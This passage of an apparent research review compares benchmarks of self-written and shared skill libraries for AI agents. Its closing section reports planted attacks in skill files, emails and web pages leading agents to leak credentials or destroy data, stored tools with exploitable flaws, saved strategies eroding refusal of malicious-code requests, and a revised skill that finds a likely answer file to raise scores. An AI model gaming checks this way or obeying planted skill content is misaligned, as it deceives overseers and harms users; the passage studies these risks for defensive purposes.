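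Li and colleagues read a small number of transcripts, chosen mainly from tasks where results differed most with and without self-written skills, and found three causes. One was that many skills went unread. In ten of the twelve runs they examined on Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the skills. The harnesses automatically show the model a list of the curated skills, which may not have included the self-written ones.

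In Claude Code, writing a skill sometimes kept the agent from completing the task. One task was to convert a 3D model to another file format. The agent writing the skill had already produced a correct file, but it left the file in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade solving the task. The run ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

The third cause was that solving agents trusted mistakes in the skills they did read. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the self-written skill stated as fact that the measurements were in millimetres, and its script converted them accordingly. Both solving runs used the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill contained a warning against this assumption. Ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the check to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens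 the example as evidence.

These causes don't fully explain the losses. An agent that never opens its skills should do about as well as one that has none, yet Codex lost 11.3 points and Gemini CLI 11.5. Runs with no recorded result could account for at most about one point of the loss on Codex and three on Gemini CLI. The transcripts came from extreme cases, so the losses on these two harnesses may usually have another cause.

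The clearest success for a self-written skill was also misleading, because the skill contained the answers to one task and would be useless for another web page. The task was to repair a web page whose layout jumped around. The agent that wrote the skill had inspected the page in the container where the check would later run, and the skill named the faulty components and the labels that the check looks for.

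*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested agents on investment tasks such as building a portfolio or estimating losses in a crisis. To test self-written skills, it required the agent to write one to three skill documents, load them again and then answer, all within one episode. The agent loaded them in 97.7% of episodes, which largely removes the problem of unread skills. The average score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones, while self-written skills doubled the median number of tokens. The curated packages also contained tested calculation scripts that the other agents lacked, so part of their lead comes from better tools. A skill written before the first attempt can contain only what the model already knows or can see in the task, and writing this down barely raised the score.

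Giving a model more source material to write skills from doesn't reliably make the skills helpful either. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models turn code repositories and long documents into skills, using five different methods. One model, MiniMax-2.5, then used the skills on 187 tasks. On the repository tasks it solved 13.8% without skills, and the five methods averaged between 10.8% and 14.4%. On the document tasks it solved 23.4% without skills, and the methods averaged between 21.4% and 25.0%. Useful skills do exist for these tasks, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent could solve with a reference skill. But their pipeline had improved the reference skills over several rounds using test results, and the five methods never saw those results.

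### Learning from attempts at the task

An agent with a growing library normally saves skills after it has tried a task. Voyager, for example, completes a task and then saves the code that worked. In SkillsBench, the agent writes its skills before it has tried the task or seen any results. Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillEvolBench* that SkillsBench tests only this "cold-start" setting. On this view, the losses in SkillsBench are weak evidence about libraries that accumulate from experience.

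*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents try a task before they write skills for it. It has 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, with several variants of each, for a total of 100 variants. For example, one task is to fill in a court form, and its variants contain different details. A model writes skills from one variant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts all the variants of that task with those skills. The benchmark includes only tasks that an agent failed at least half the time without skills and could solve with human-written ones. The table gives the average success rate over six skill-writing models from Anthropic and Google.

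| How the skills came about | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No skills | 10.2 |
| Model writes them in one pass, without an attempt | 30.4 |
| Model attempts the task, reviews its own run and revises | 31.1 |
| Model attempts the task and asks a teacher for hints | 27.5 |
| Model follows Anthropic's skill-creator procedure | 27.3 |
| People write them | 74.5 |

Skills written in one pass tripled the success rate here, although similar skills lowered it in SkillsBench. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. If an agent succeeds only 10% of the time, a bad skill can lower its success rate by at most 10 points, while Codex in SkillsBench could lose almost 47.

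Models that tried the task and then revised their skills scored only 0.6 points higher than models that wrote them in one pass. Even the best pairing of model and method closed only about 45% of the gap in score between using no skills and using human-written ones. The skills worked equally well on new variants of a task and on the variant they were written from, so the models had not just memorised one case. According to Zhong and colleagues, the skills left out steps that every variant needs.

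The teacher in the fourth row is a model that has read the human-written skills. It answers the agent's questions after a failed attempt but doesn't reveal the skills. Zhong and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback for four rounds on three office tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the skills. With the teacher's hints, success kept rising through the fourth round. When the model revised its skills from its own runs, success rose briefly after the first revision and then fell sharply. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern drift. Without new information, the model keeps rewording the skill and gradually leads the solving agent away from the correct steps.

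The evidence for this contrast is thin because it comes from three tasks and one model. In the main experiment, which had fewer rounds, feedback from the model's own runs worked better on average than the teacher's hints (31.1% against 27.5%). One reason may be that the solving agent used only 60% of the skills written with a teacher. But using more of the skills doesn't guarantee success. The agent used 84% of the skills from the skill-creator procedure, which had the lowest success rate of the four methods.

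Seeing more examples didn't help the model write better skills either. On the same three office tasks, skills that Sonnet wrote in one pass from a single variant led to success in 56.7% of cases. This fell to 23.3% when Sonnet saw three variants and 27.8% when it saw five. With more variants, the model wrote fewer and vaguer skills and left out the details that had made the first ones useful. A library that merges several experiences into one general skill could lose useful details in the same way.

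### Three tasks to learn from and three harder ones

*SkillEvolBench* comes closer to a library that grows in use. Its 180 tasks are divided into 30 families of six, and the tasks in a family need the same basic procedure, such as fetching all the records from a web service that returns them one page at a time. The first three tasks in each family are for learning, and consist of a standard case, a case that exposes a missing step, and a case that looks different but needs the same procedure. After each learning task, a separate model call reads a summary of the run and the results of the checks, then writes a skill, revises one or leaves the library unchanged.

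Lei and colleagues then freeze the library, so the agent can use its skills but can't change them, even to fix a bad one. They give the agent three harder tasks: one hides the need for the procedure inside a broader request, one offers a shortcut that would pass superficial checks, and one requires combining the procedure with other skills.

Their most useful control replaces the skills with summarised transcripts of the family's learning tasks. If a skill captures what matters in a run, it should help at least as much as the transcript it came from. The researchers also supplied curated skills that deliberately left out some steps, to see whether agents could fill them in from experience. They tested ten models in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The table shows average results on the frozen test tasks.

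| What the agent had | Success on test tasks (%) | Change from no skills |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7 | |
| Transcripts of the learning tasks | 37.6 | +2.9 |
| Self-written skills, written before any attempt | 32.1 | −2.6 |
| Self-written skills, revised after failures | 32.1 | −2.6 |
| Self-written skills, revised after every learning task | 35.1 | +0.4 |
| Curated skills, never revised | 32.2 | −2.4 |
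| Curated skills, revised after failures | 34.0 | −0.7 |
| Curated skills, revised after every learning task | 35.5 | +0.8 |

Learning from experience therefore doesn't make self-written skills helpful in this benchmark. When the library changed only after failures, eight of the ten models did worse than without skills. Revising it after every learning task brought the average back to about its level without skills. The gain of 0.4 points is effectively zero, since each model faced 90 test tasks and a single task is worth 1.1 points.

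The libraries did help with the tasks they came from. Lei and colleagues reran the learning tasks with the finished libraries, and Claude Opus 4.6, revising after failures, solved 48.9% of them, compared with 38.9% without skills. On the new test tasks, its success rate fell from 37.8% to 32.2% with the libraries. The skills contained repairs to particular problems that didn't carry over to the new tasks.

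In these tests, plain transcripts of past runs did best by a small margin, ahead of the skill library. Lei and colleagues conclude that models lose useful detail when they condense a run into a skill. The comparison favours transcripts in one respect, because the harness knew each task's family and fetched matching transcripts. An agent in ordinary use would have to find the right transcript among many unrelated ones.

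### One success, tested on the same task

The most favourable results for self-written skills come from *MUSE-Autoskill*, in which Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance describe an agent that turns its own successful runs into skills. The agent can attach tests to a skill and keeps notes on how each skill performs. They compared it with Codex and Claude Code on 75 tasks from SkillsBench, with all three agents running GPT-5.5. Each agent first attempted every task without skills and wrote a skill wherever it had a usable run. It then attempted each task that had a skill five more times, using that skill. Tasks without a skill counted as zero.

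| Average score (%) | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44.8 | 47.5 | 57.6 |
| Claude Code | 42.4 | 44.3 | 56.2 |
| MUSE-Autoskill | 47.0 | 53.4 | 59.7 |

MUSE-Autoskill wrote skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47, it scored 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with its own. Without skills, it must have scored almost nothing on the other 28 tasks, because 74.9% of 47 tasks and its overall score of 47.0% on all 75 both come to about 35 tasks' worth of points. Its own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time, but did not help with the 28 it almost always failed. With human-written skills, it earned about a quarter of the available points on those 28.

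If an agent saves skills only after solving a task, its library can't contain a method for a task it has never solved. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents should also extract partial lessons from failed runs.

Testing a skill on the task that produced it may also overstate the gain, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Some individual results are still impressive. MUSE-Autoskill went from two successes in five runs to five in five on a task to design a car's cruise control, where curated skills lowered the average pass rate in SkillsBench. Other skills failed even on the task that produced them. One recorded how the agent had tuned the controls of a simulated heating system. The readings varied from run to run, the recorded method sometimes chose unstable settings, and success fell from 80% to 20%.

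Lin and colleagues also ran the 100 variants from SkillLearnBench, which test reuse more fairly. MUSE-Autoskill succeeded on 43 without skills, 48 with its own skills and 72 with human-written ones. Codex went from 39 to 40 with its own skills and Claude Code from 33 to 37. Each variant had only one attempt, so gains this small could be luck.

Skills written by MUSE-Autoskill transferred to another agent, Hermes Agent. On the 75 SkillsBench tasks, Hermes Agent scored 37.2% without skills, 48.0% with human-written skills and 51.9% with MUSE-Autoskill's skills. It scored 37.0% with Codex's skills. The same model wrote the MUSE-Autoskill and Codex skills, and each set covered 47 tasks, so the quality of the writing mattered.

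MUSE-Autoskill used a median of 364,000 tokens to write a skill. Using the skill saved about 80,000 tokens per run compared with working without skills, so it takes around five reuses to save as many tokens as writing the skill used. Ordinary work doesn't guarantee that much reuse, unlike a benchmark that repeats each task five times.

### Checks that the agent builds for itself

Most of these methods learn from a benchmark's official checks or from a successful run, and real work often provides neither. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only the task description and access to the web. The agent searches for documentation and testable facts, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. It drafts up to four skills for the task, while a separate model session turns the facts into automatic tests. The agent then tries the skills and, if the tests fail, revises them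 for up to three rounds. The harness filters searches that could lead to the benchmark's answers.

On SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 25.5% to 43.6% with skills written by OpenSkill, close to the 44.5% it reached with human-written ones. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.0% to 42.1%, against 44.8% with human-written skills. When the models wrote skills in one pass without the web, Opus fell to 23.9% and GPT-5.2 rose to 32.2%. Because OpenSkill writes new skills for every task, the experiment shows that an agent can prepare well for a task it is about to do, but not that a library improves as the agent moves from one task to the next.

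Yan and colleagues compared the agent's self-made tests with the official checks in 84 cases. The official checks gave some credit 57% of the time when the agent's own tests passed and 31% of the time when they failed. Passing a self-made test is therefore some evidence that a skill works, but a library that admitted every skill that passed would include many that don't work.

Revising skills against such tests for too long makes them worse. Yan and colleagues varied the limit on rounds for Opus on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning. Opus scored 82.7% with a limit of three rounds, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. It scored 81.6% without any skills, so the two longer procedures did worse than using no skills. This resembles the drift in SkillLearnBench, except that here the skills adapt too closely to flawed tests. Removing the web search, the tests or both also lowered the score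 below 81.6%. Only the complete method beat the agent without skills, by 1.1 points.

### Similar tasks, larger libraries and stronger models

Self-written skills seem to help most when nearly the same task comes back, such as a monthly sales report. MUSE-Autoskill gained about 10 points on the same tasks and 5 on variants with different details. In *SkillEvolBench*, where the test tasks were related but harder, the best self-written libraries gained almost nothing. These results come from different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

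The kind of work also matters. In *SkillEvolBench*, success rates on the test tasks differed by 42 points between the easiest and hardest of the six areas of work, but by only about 5 points between the best and worst choices of skills or transcripts. Agents with skills did comparatively well on tasks that required combining procedures in coding and document work, but no agent solved any such tasks in communication and scheduling, whatever skills or transcripts it had.

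Agents often solve fewer tasks with a larger library. Lei and colleagues tested this by requiring every revision to add or update a supporting file, such as a script or a reference document. Gemini 3 Flash fell from solving 35.6% of the test tasks without skills to 27.8% with its self-written library, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 35.6% to 30.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose slightly, from 37.8% to 40.0%. Many of the extra files seem to have distracted the agent with details that applied only to the original task.

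SkillsBench shows a similar pattern for curated skills. Scores rose 18.0 points on tasks with one skill, 19.0 on tasks with two or three, and 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Each group contained different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause. Very long skills raised scores by only 0.7 points, though just five tasks had them. Length isn't always a disadvantage. MUSE-Autoskill's skills had a median of 310 lines, nearly twice that of the human-written ones, and Hermes Agent did better with them than with any others.

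Even a good skill doesn't help if the agent doesn't find it. In SkillsBench, agents usually opened the curated skills, and most of the remaining failures came after the skill was opened. On Codex and Gemini CLI, however, agents often didn't read the self-written skills.

Stronger models are not reliably better at writing skills. In SkillLearnBench, the same agent solved tasks using skills that three Claude models had each written in one pass. Its success rate was 30.3% with skills from the small Haiku 4.5, 38.8% with those from the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 28.2% with those from the largest, Opus 4.6. In SkillEvolBench, weaker models had more trouble using the skills in the library. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the ten models, did worse with skills than without them in seven of nine set-ups, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with them in seven of nine.

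All the models in these benchmarks came out before September 2026, so newer ones may write better skills. They will also solve more tasks without skills, which leaves less for a skill to add. Even with the same model, GPT-5.5, results depended heavily on the method. Codex lost 11.3 points in SkillsBench with skills written before any attempt. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, Codex gained 2.7 points with skills from its own successful runs, and MUSE-Autoskill gained 6.5.

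## Libraries shared by several agents

In most of the benchmarks above, one agent built a library and then used it. Robotics researchers and makers of personal assistants also let many agents add to the same library. A new entry then reaches agents that have no information about the run that produced it, so it matters a lot who checks the entry first.

### A fresh agent repeats the repair

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nvidia and four universities that writes control programs for robots. A *coordinator* agent chooses the tasks and assigns each one to a separate coding agent, called an *actor*. The actor writes a Python program that calls ready-made functions for perception, planning and movement, runs it in a simulator, and repairs it. Actors never see each other's conversations and share only the skill library. The coordinator decides what goes into the library.

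In one task, a simulated household robot had to pick up a radio from a table. The first program found the radio but couldn't reach it. The harness records every function call with its inputs, its result, and images from just before and after. From this record, the actor saw that the route planner kept returning errors. The program had picked a standing position within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the margin the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions. The actor wrote a routine that tries several directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio. Only the general repair entered the library as a skill, which is to try other directions around the object before looking and grasping again if the planner keeps failing near an obstacle.

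Each actor reports in a fixed form the failure it saw, the repair that worked, any pattern that might transfer, quirks of this one task, and its success rate on the practice layouts. A new agent, the *verifier*, then receives only the proposed skill and attempts the same task on some of the layouts. It marks each entry as sound, defective or untested. The coordinator admits an entry only if it is reusable, uses only permitted functions, and worked for the verifier too.

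An actor learns a lot from its own debugging that it may forget to write down. A verifier without that history has to work from the text, as a later reader would, so it will probably fail if the text leaves out something essential. However, the verifier repeats the task that produced the skill, so the check gives little evidence about other tasks. The verifier also runs on the same model as the actor, so it may fill in steps that a weaker model would miss, as happened in Lan and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues add that the check happens only once, so an old entry may become stale or misleading as the library grows.

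### What ASPIRE's library added

The main tests used Claude Opus 4.6. LIBERO-Pro consists of short tasks for one simulated robot arm, with either the objects moved or the instruction changed to ask for something else. On 60 of these tasks, ASPIRE succeeded in 72% of trials, compared with 18% for CaP-Agent0, a coding agent with a fixed skill library, and 13% for π0.5, a neural network trained on demonstrations. On seven tasks from another simulator, Robosuite, ASPIRE scored 81% and CaP-Agent0 68%. ASPIRE had an advantage in these comparisons because its actors had practised each task on other layouts, while CaP-Agent0 wrote a new program for every trial.

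The LIBERO-Pro results don't show how much the library helps on its own. Claude scored 14% with only 15 example programs to work from, 62% with the call records and the library, and 72% when it could also search through many candidate programs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that the rise from 14% to 62% came from the records and the library together.

A separate experiment varied only the library. ASPIRE built the library from up to 90 short tasks, then wrote one program for each of 20 longer, unseen tasks, without debugging. The table shows the average success rate as a percentage.

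| Tasks behind the library | 0 | 25 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved | 0.0 | 5.6 | 13.8 | 22.6 |
| Task changed | 9.4 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 38.3 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 13.7 | 21.5 | 30.5 |

The average rose steadily, but results on individual tasks fluctuated because each depended on a single program. On one task with soup and tomato sauce, success went from 78% to 68%, then 2%, then 70% as the library grew. Half of the 20 tasks stayed at zero even with the full library.

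When the actors can debug, strong models seem to need the library less. On ten LIBERO-Pro tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.6% with an empty library and 97.0% when it carried skills over between tasks. GPT-6 Astra rose from 94.4% to 97.0%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. Opus 5's gain came from one task, pushing a plate to a stove, where its score rose from 14% to 88%. Results vary a lot between runs, though. In three runs with Opus 4.6, each starting from a clean library, the success rate for opening one drawer was 0%, 100% and 0%.

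Skills from ASPIRE also helped a different model on a different robot. Lu and colleagues took three skills from the simulated one-armed robot and gave them to GPT-5.5, which was programming a real robot with two arms. Successes at lifting a soda can rose from 13 to 19 in 20 attempts, and the tokens used before the first success fell from 62 million to 6.6 million. Successes on a drawer task rose from 0 to 11 in 20. The robot could already put a bowl on a plate every time, but GPT-5.5 needed about 40% fewer tokens with the skill. People chose a matching skill for each task, so the test did not measure whether GPT-5.5 could have found the right one in a large library.

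### Practice before anyone asks

ASPIRE works through a list of tasks that people supply. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, built RATs, short for Robotics Agent Teams, whose agents invent tasks to practise before any user gives them one. A model looks at the scene, the library and past failures and suggests several tasks. The harness then picks the one with the highest score

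N(τ) · F(τ), where F(τ) = 4r(1 − r)

N(τ) measures how new the task τ is. Each pairing of an object with a skill counts as 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier attempts, and N is the average over the pairings in the task. The number r is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills have succeeded, and F is highest when r is one half. A task with a new pairing and skills that succeed 90% of the time scores 1 × 0.36 = 0.36. A task that the team has tried three times, with skills that succeed half the time, scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the team practises the second task.

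After a success, RATs extracts functions from the program and adds them to the library as *experimental*. Functions that keep working become *verified* and are favoured in retrieval. Functions that keep failing become *deprecated* and are hidden from the planner. RATs therefore checks a skill lightly at first and keeps checking it during use, whereas ASPIRE checks it thoroughly once.

The first check and the later record both depend on models that judge from images whether the robot succeeded, and these models make mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a test of thirteen detectors of failed robot actions. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. A model that wrongly accepts a function may accept it again later, so repeated use doesn't fully correct the first mistake.

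RATs practised 50 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers then froze the library. The table gives the average success rate (%) on LIBERO-Pro tasks that RATs had not practised, for CaP-Agent0 with the library added and for RATs' own team of agents.

| Agents at test time | No practice | Practice on random tasks | Practice on chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 32.3 |
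| RATs' own team | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.3 |

Practice on chosen tasks added eight or nine points in each row. The team, which plans, verifies and retries, added 12 to 14 points in each column, so most of RATs' lead over CaP-Agent0 comes from the team rather than the library. The skills also raised CaP-Agent0's success rate in Robosuite from 40.3% to 49.1%. On a real robot, it succeeded in 31 of 80 trials with the skills and 24 of 80 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

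The scoring formula rewards only tasks that are new and moderately difficult, regardless of whether anyone will need the skill later. Practising before any request therefore doesn't show that the agent is planning for the future, even though it looks that way. The researchers decided that practice was worthwhile and limited it to 50 tasks.

### A folder without a set format

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) leaves the format of stored material to the agent, whereas ASPIRE prescribes a form for findings and RATs stores functions with descriptions. The paper describes AMP1, a system built at Apple in which a general-purpose model looks through the robot's cameras and moves the arm with short pieces of code. An extended version, AMP1+, adds a folder that the agent reads at the start of every episode and can write to. The agent typically keeps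 a file of notes and a Python library there, and imports the library in later episodes.

Four instances of Claude Opus 5.5 practise a task at the same time, each on a different layout. One of them, with its own episode still in context, then reads the records and results of all the practice so far, writes the next version of the folder, and decides whether to continue. In one task, the robot had to add a tile to a row of mahjong tiles, and the instructions didn't mention that the tile had to be the right way up. One instance failed and another succeeded. The instance updating the folder compared their last camera images, noticed that one tile was upside down, and recorded which end was the top. An agent with only the failed run could not have made this comparison.

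The next four instances use each new version of the folder without prior testing, and their results serve as the check. The instance that writes the following version can see how each earlier version performed.

On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, success rose from 26.4% without practice to 84.1% after up to 48 practice episodes per task. The 84.1% is a favourable figure because Bagherieh and colleagues repeated the practice five times per task and evaluated the run that succeeded most often. When Opus instead kept one folder for all 42 tasks and tried each task once, it reached 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success on the last twelve, which it had not yet tried, had risen from 24% to 47%. The early notes covered the robot's coordinate frames and physical limits, which matter in every task. The researchers ran this test with the tasks in only one order.

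During practice, Opus succeeded about as often when it could keep only code (81.0%) as when it could keep only notes (82.2%), because it put its notes into code comments or described procedures exactly enough to program them again. When the researchers let it write both and then removed one, success fell to 64.0% with the code alone and 71.2% with the notes alone.

Weaker models did much better with Opus's folders than with their own. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 47.2% with folders from its own practice to 69.5% with Opus's, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's from 19.3% to 45.4%, and Claude Haiku 5.5's from 19.8% to 42.7%. Lan and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The results may differ because AMP1+ stores working code, which leaves fewer steps for the model using it to fill in.

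### Skills from many users' conversations

In these robot systems, a research group runs all the agents. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a library at Alibaba that draws on the OpenClaw-like assistants of many users who don't interact with each other. The system uploads a record of each session to a central model, the *evolver*, which groups the records by the skill used. If a skill worked for one user and failed for another, the evolver can compare the two sessions. It then revises the skill, writes a new one or changes nothing.

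At night, idle user machines run the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day. A model compares the results, and the system sends the better version to all users. Ma and colleagues argue that the shared library can't get worse because only improvements enter it, but this assumes that the comparison never makes a mistake.

The experiment simulated eight users over six days with Qwen3-Max, on four kinds of task. Scores rose in all four, including from 22.7% to 34.6% in search and from 24% to 32% in safety. The log of nightly decisions makes these gains less convincing. The entire safety gain came on the fifth day, after a night when the evolver produced no new skill. The system had retested the same skills, got a higher score, and kept it as the new best. The second of two gains in search also followed such a night. Keeping the best result of several noisy tests raises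 scores even if the skills stay the same.

The nightly test can also reward the wrong thing. One revised skill contained an instruction to look around for task files when an expected file was missing. In an object-detection task, this helped the agent find a file called `gt_boxes.json`. "GT" usually stands for "ground truth", so the file probably held the correct answers. If it did, the skill would raise the score without making the agent better at detecting objects.

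Some revisions also suit only one set-up. In a task about Slack messages, the evolver wrote the correct port number for a service into the skill, which saved the agent several failed calls. The same number would mislead a user whose service runs on another port, unless the nightly test ran on that user's machine.

### The library against the model, the feedback and the curriculum

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which an agent writes a robot program, receives a report on how it performed, and revises it. They varied the parts of the system one at a time, testing 631 configurations in about 28,000 simulated runs. People supplied the library, which contained 30 general skills in the SKILL.md format and, in some experiments, expert skills for the task. The study therefore measures how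 agents use a library and doesn't test libraries that agents write.

| What the researchers varied | Lowest final success (%) | Highest final success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44 (DeepSeek V4) | 81 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Stage of the run that the report covers | 25 (whole episode) | 52 (each skill) |
| How the report describes positions | 19 (outcome only) | 52 (relative to objects, with parts labelled) |
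| Curriculum | 46 (none) | 52 (exact positions first, then cameras) |

The rows use different tasks and models, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable. Chen and colleagues don't directly compare results with and without the library, but two of their experiments suggest a comparison. With the expert skills, Claude Opus 5 started at 45% and reached 74% after two rounds of feedback. In the feedback experiments, it started at 3% and reached 52% at best, probably because it had no expert skills there. If so, the expert skills added about 40 points before feedback and about 20 afterwards, a larger effect than the curriculum had and about as large as the effect of feedback.

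The curriculum had a small effect on average, but it helped a lot on some tasks and hurt a lot on others. Agents that first practised with exact object positions later scored 86% at threading a part through a hole, compared with 2% for agents that used cameras throughout. They scored 16% at hanging up a tool, compared with 63% for the camera-only agents. Agents tended to keep the structure of their early programs, which helped only if that structure still worked without exact positions.

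Models used the same library differently. New code made up 24% of the first program for Opus 5, 18% for Opus 5.5 and 12% for Claude Fable 5.1. The share was 4% to 7% for Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, and these four improved by at most seven points with feedback. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills limit weaker models but give stronger ones something to build on. This is a correlation, and models that are good at repairing programs may also just write more code.

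AMP1 tests more directly whether supplied routines help strong models. When Bagherieh and colleagues added ready-made routines for grasping and placing, the six weakest of 13 models improved by up to 17.6 points, while the four strongest got worse by up to 7.5. The routines retried failed grasps internally and reported only whether they had worked, so a strong model got no information about what had gone wrong. The best level of detail for a shared library therefore depends on the strength of the model using it.

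### Different writers, readers and users

| | Who writes | Who checks | Who reads | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE | Actors propose skills, the coordinator adds them | A fresh agent, then the coordinator | Later actors, and in one test another model on another robot | People supply the tasks, the coordinator orders them |
| RATs | A team of agents, after a successful practice task | Models that judge success, then the record of later use | The same team, or another system | A model proposes practice tasks under people's formula, and people set the test tasks |
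| AMP1+ | One of four parallel instances | No one beforehand, then the next round's results | All instances in the next round, or weaker models | People set the tasks, the agent decides when to stop practising |
| SkillClaw | A central evolver | A model that compares old and new versions overnight | Every user's assistant | Each user for their own tasks, the operator for the library |

In a shared library, the t in L(t) counts updates to the library rather than the episodes of any one agent. Suppose ten actors read version 5 at the same time, work independently, and each send back a report. The coordinator uses the ten reports to make version 6, and an eleventh actor then starts its first episode with lessons from all ten runs.

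Sharing also means that the user whose assistant spends time developing a skill may not be the one who benefits from it. In SkillClaw, one user's assistant may spend an hour finding a procedure that saves another user the same hour. Ma and colleagues consider it an advantage that users don't notice any of this. But it also means that strangers' conversations can change a user's assistant overnight, or give it a bad skill, without the user requesting or approving the change.

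Whoever runs the coordinator or the evolver is the closest thing a shared library has to an owner, because they set the admission rules and can remove entries. Removing an entry requires knowing where it came from. ASPIRE stores the source task, the practice layouts and the test result with each skill. In SkillClaw, one revision may combine evidence from many users' sessions, so to undo one user's influence, an operator would have to work out which lines of the skill it had shaped.

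## Harmful behaviour passed on through a library

A library can store a harmful procedure as easily as a useful one, and every later episode that loads it can repeat the harm. Harmful procedures can get in when an agent saves a mistake from ordinary work, when an outsider plants harmful content in a skill or in material that an agent turns into one, or when an agent writes its own bad tendencies into a skill. Researchers have measured saved mistakes and planted content directly, but much of the case about agents' own tendencies still rests on argument.

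### Mistakes that agents save

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an agent writes a tool for a harmless task and then faces a similar but risky one. Their agent plans a task, writes Python code to carry it out, and saves functions that could be useful again. Its prompt includes a promised reward for creating helpful tools but no instruction to look for security problems.

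Each of the 25 test cases covers a different type of software weakness and consists of two requests. In one case, the user asks the agent to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent may write a general tool for this. The user then asks it to unpack a second archive, which may be designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second request safely and, if not, whether the fault lay in the stored tool or in how the agent used it.

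| Model | Unsafe on second request (%) | Tool itself unsafe (%) | Sound tool, unsafe use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 48 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 | 28 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68 | 48 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 28 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 24 | 32 |
| Average | 65.5 | 34.5 | 31.0 |

Each case changes a model's rate by four percentage points, so most of the differences between models are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest rate, was also the judge. Every agent received the harmless request before the risky one, so the rates don't show how often the same models would have been as careless without a stored tool.

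In nearly half of the unsafe runs, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new situation required. An admission check that looks only at the tool would miss these runs. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify the patients. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each tool before it enters the library and having a model judge its safety again at each reuse, but did not test this.

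One experiment tested stored experience, which is closer to written skills. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B distilled strategies from three rounds of repairing ordinary software. With these strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Adding an instruction to treat the strategies as references and decide independently raised the rate to only 66.9%.

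In a simulated customer service department, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to favour refunds in general. This was one simulation, but it suggests that a single mistake can become a habit if feedback rewards it.

People who publish skills make mistakes too. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills held in March 2026 by ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills. Of the skills whose outside software packages they could check, 49.6% relied on a package version with a publicly known vulnerability, but input from an agent could reach the vulnerable code in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but more dangerous. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which input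 from an agent could end up running as a command, and they exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tried in a sealed-off test environment.

### Skills that outsiders plant

An agent may treat a web page with some suspicion, but it reads a skill file as instructions for doing its job. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes, using 120 cases they built from five kinds of professional work, including finance, law and healthcare. In each case, the agent works with an ordinary user over a long conversation and encounters harmful content in a skill file, an email or a web page. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action.

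On average, attacks succeeded in 69.4% of cases through skill files, 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages. These averages cover seven combinations of model and harness, three of which use Claude Sonnet 4.6, the safest model in the test. For the five models on OpenClaw alone, the averages are 75.5%, 60.5% and 43.0%. The order can change with the harness. When Sonnet ran under Nanobot, a lighter framework, email attacks succeeded more often (62.5%) than skill-file attacks (50.0%). Sonnet never passed on login details or destroyed data in any of the OpenClaw cases, whereas GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

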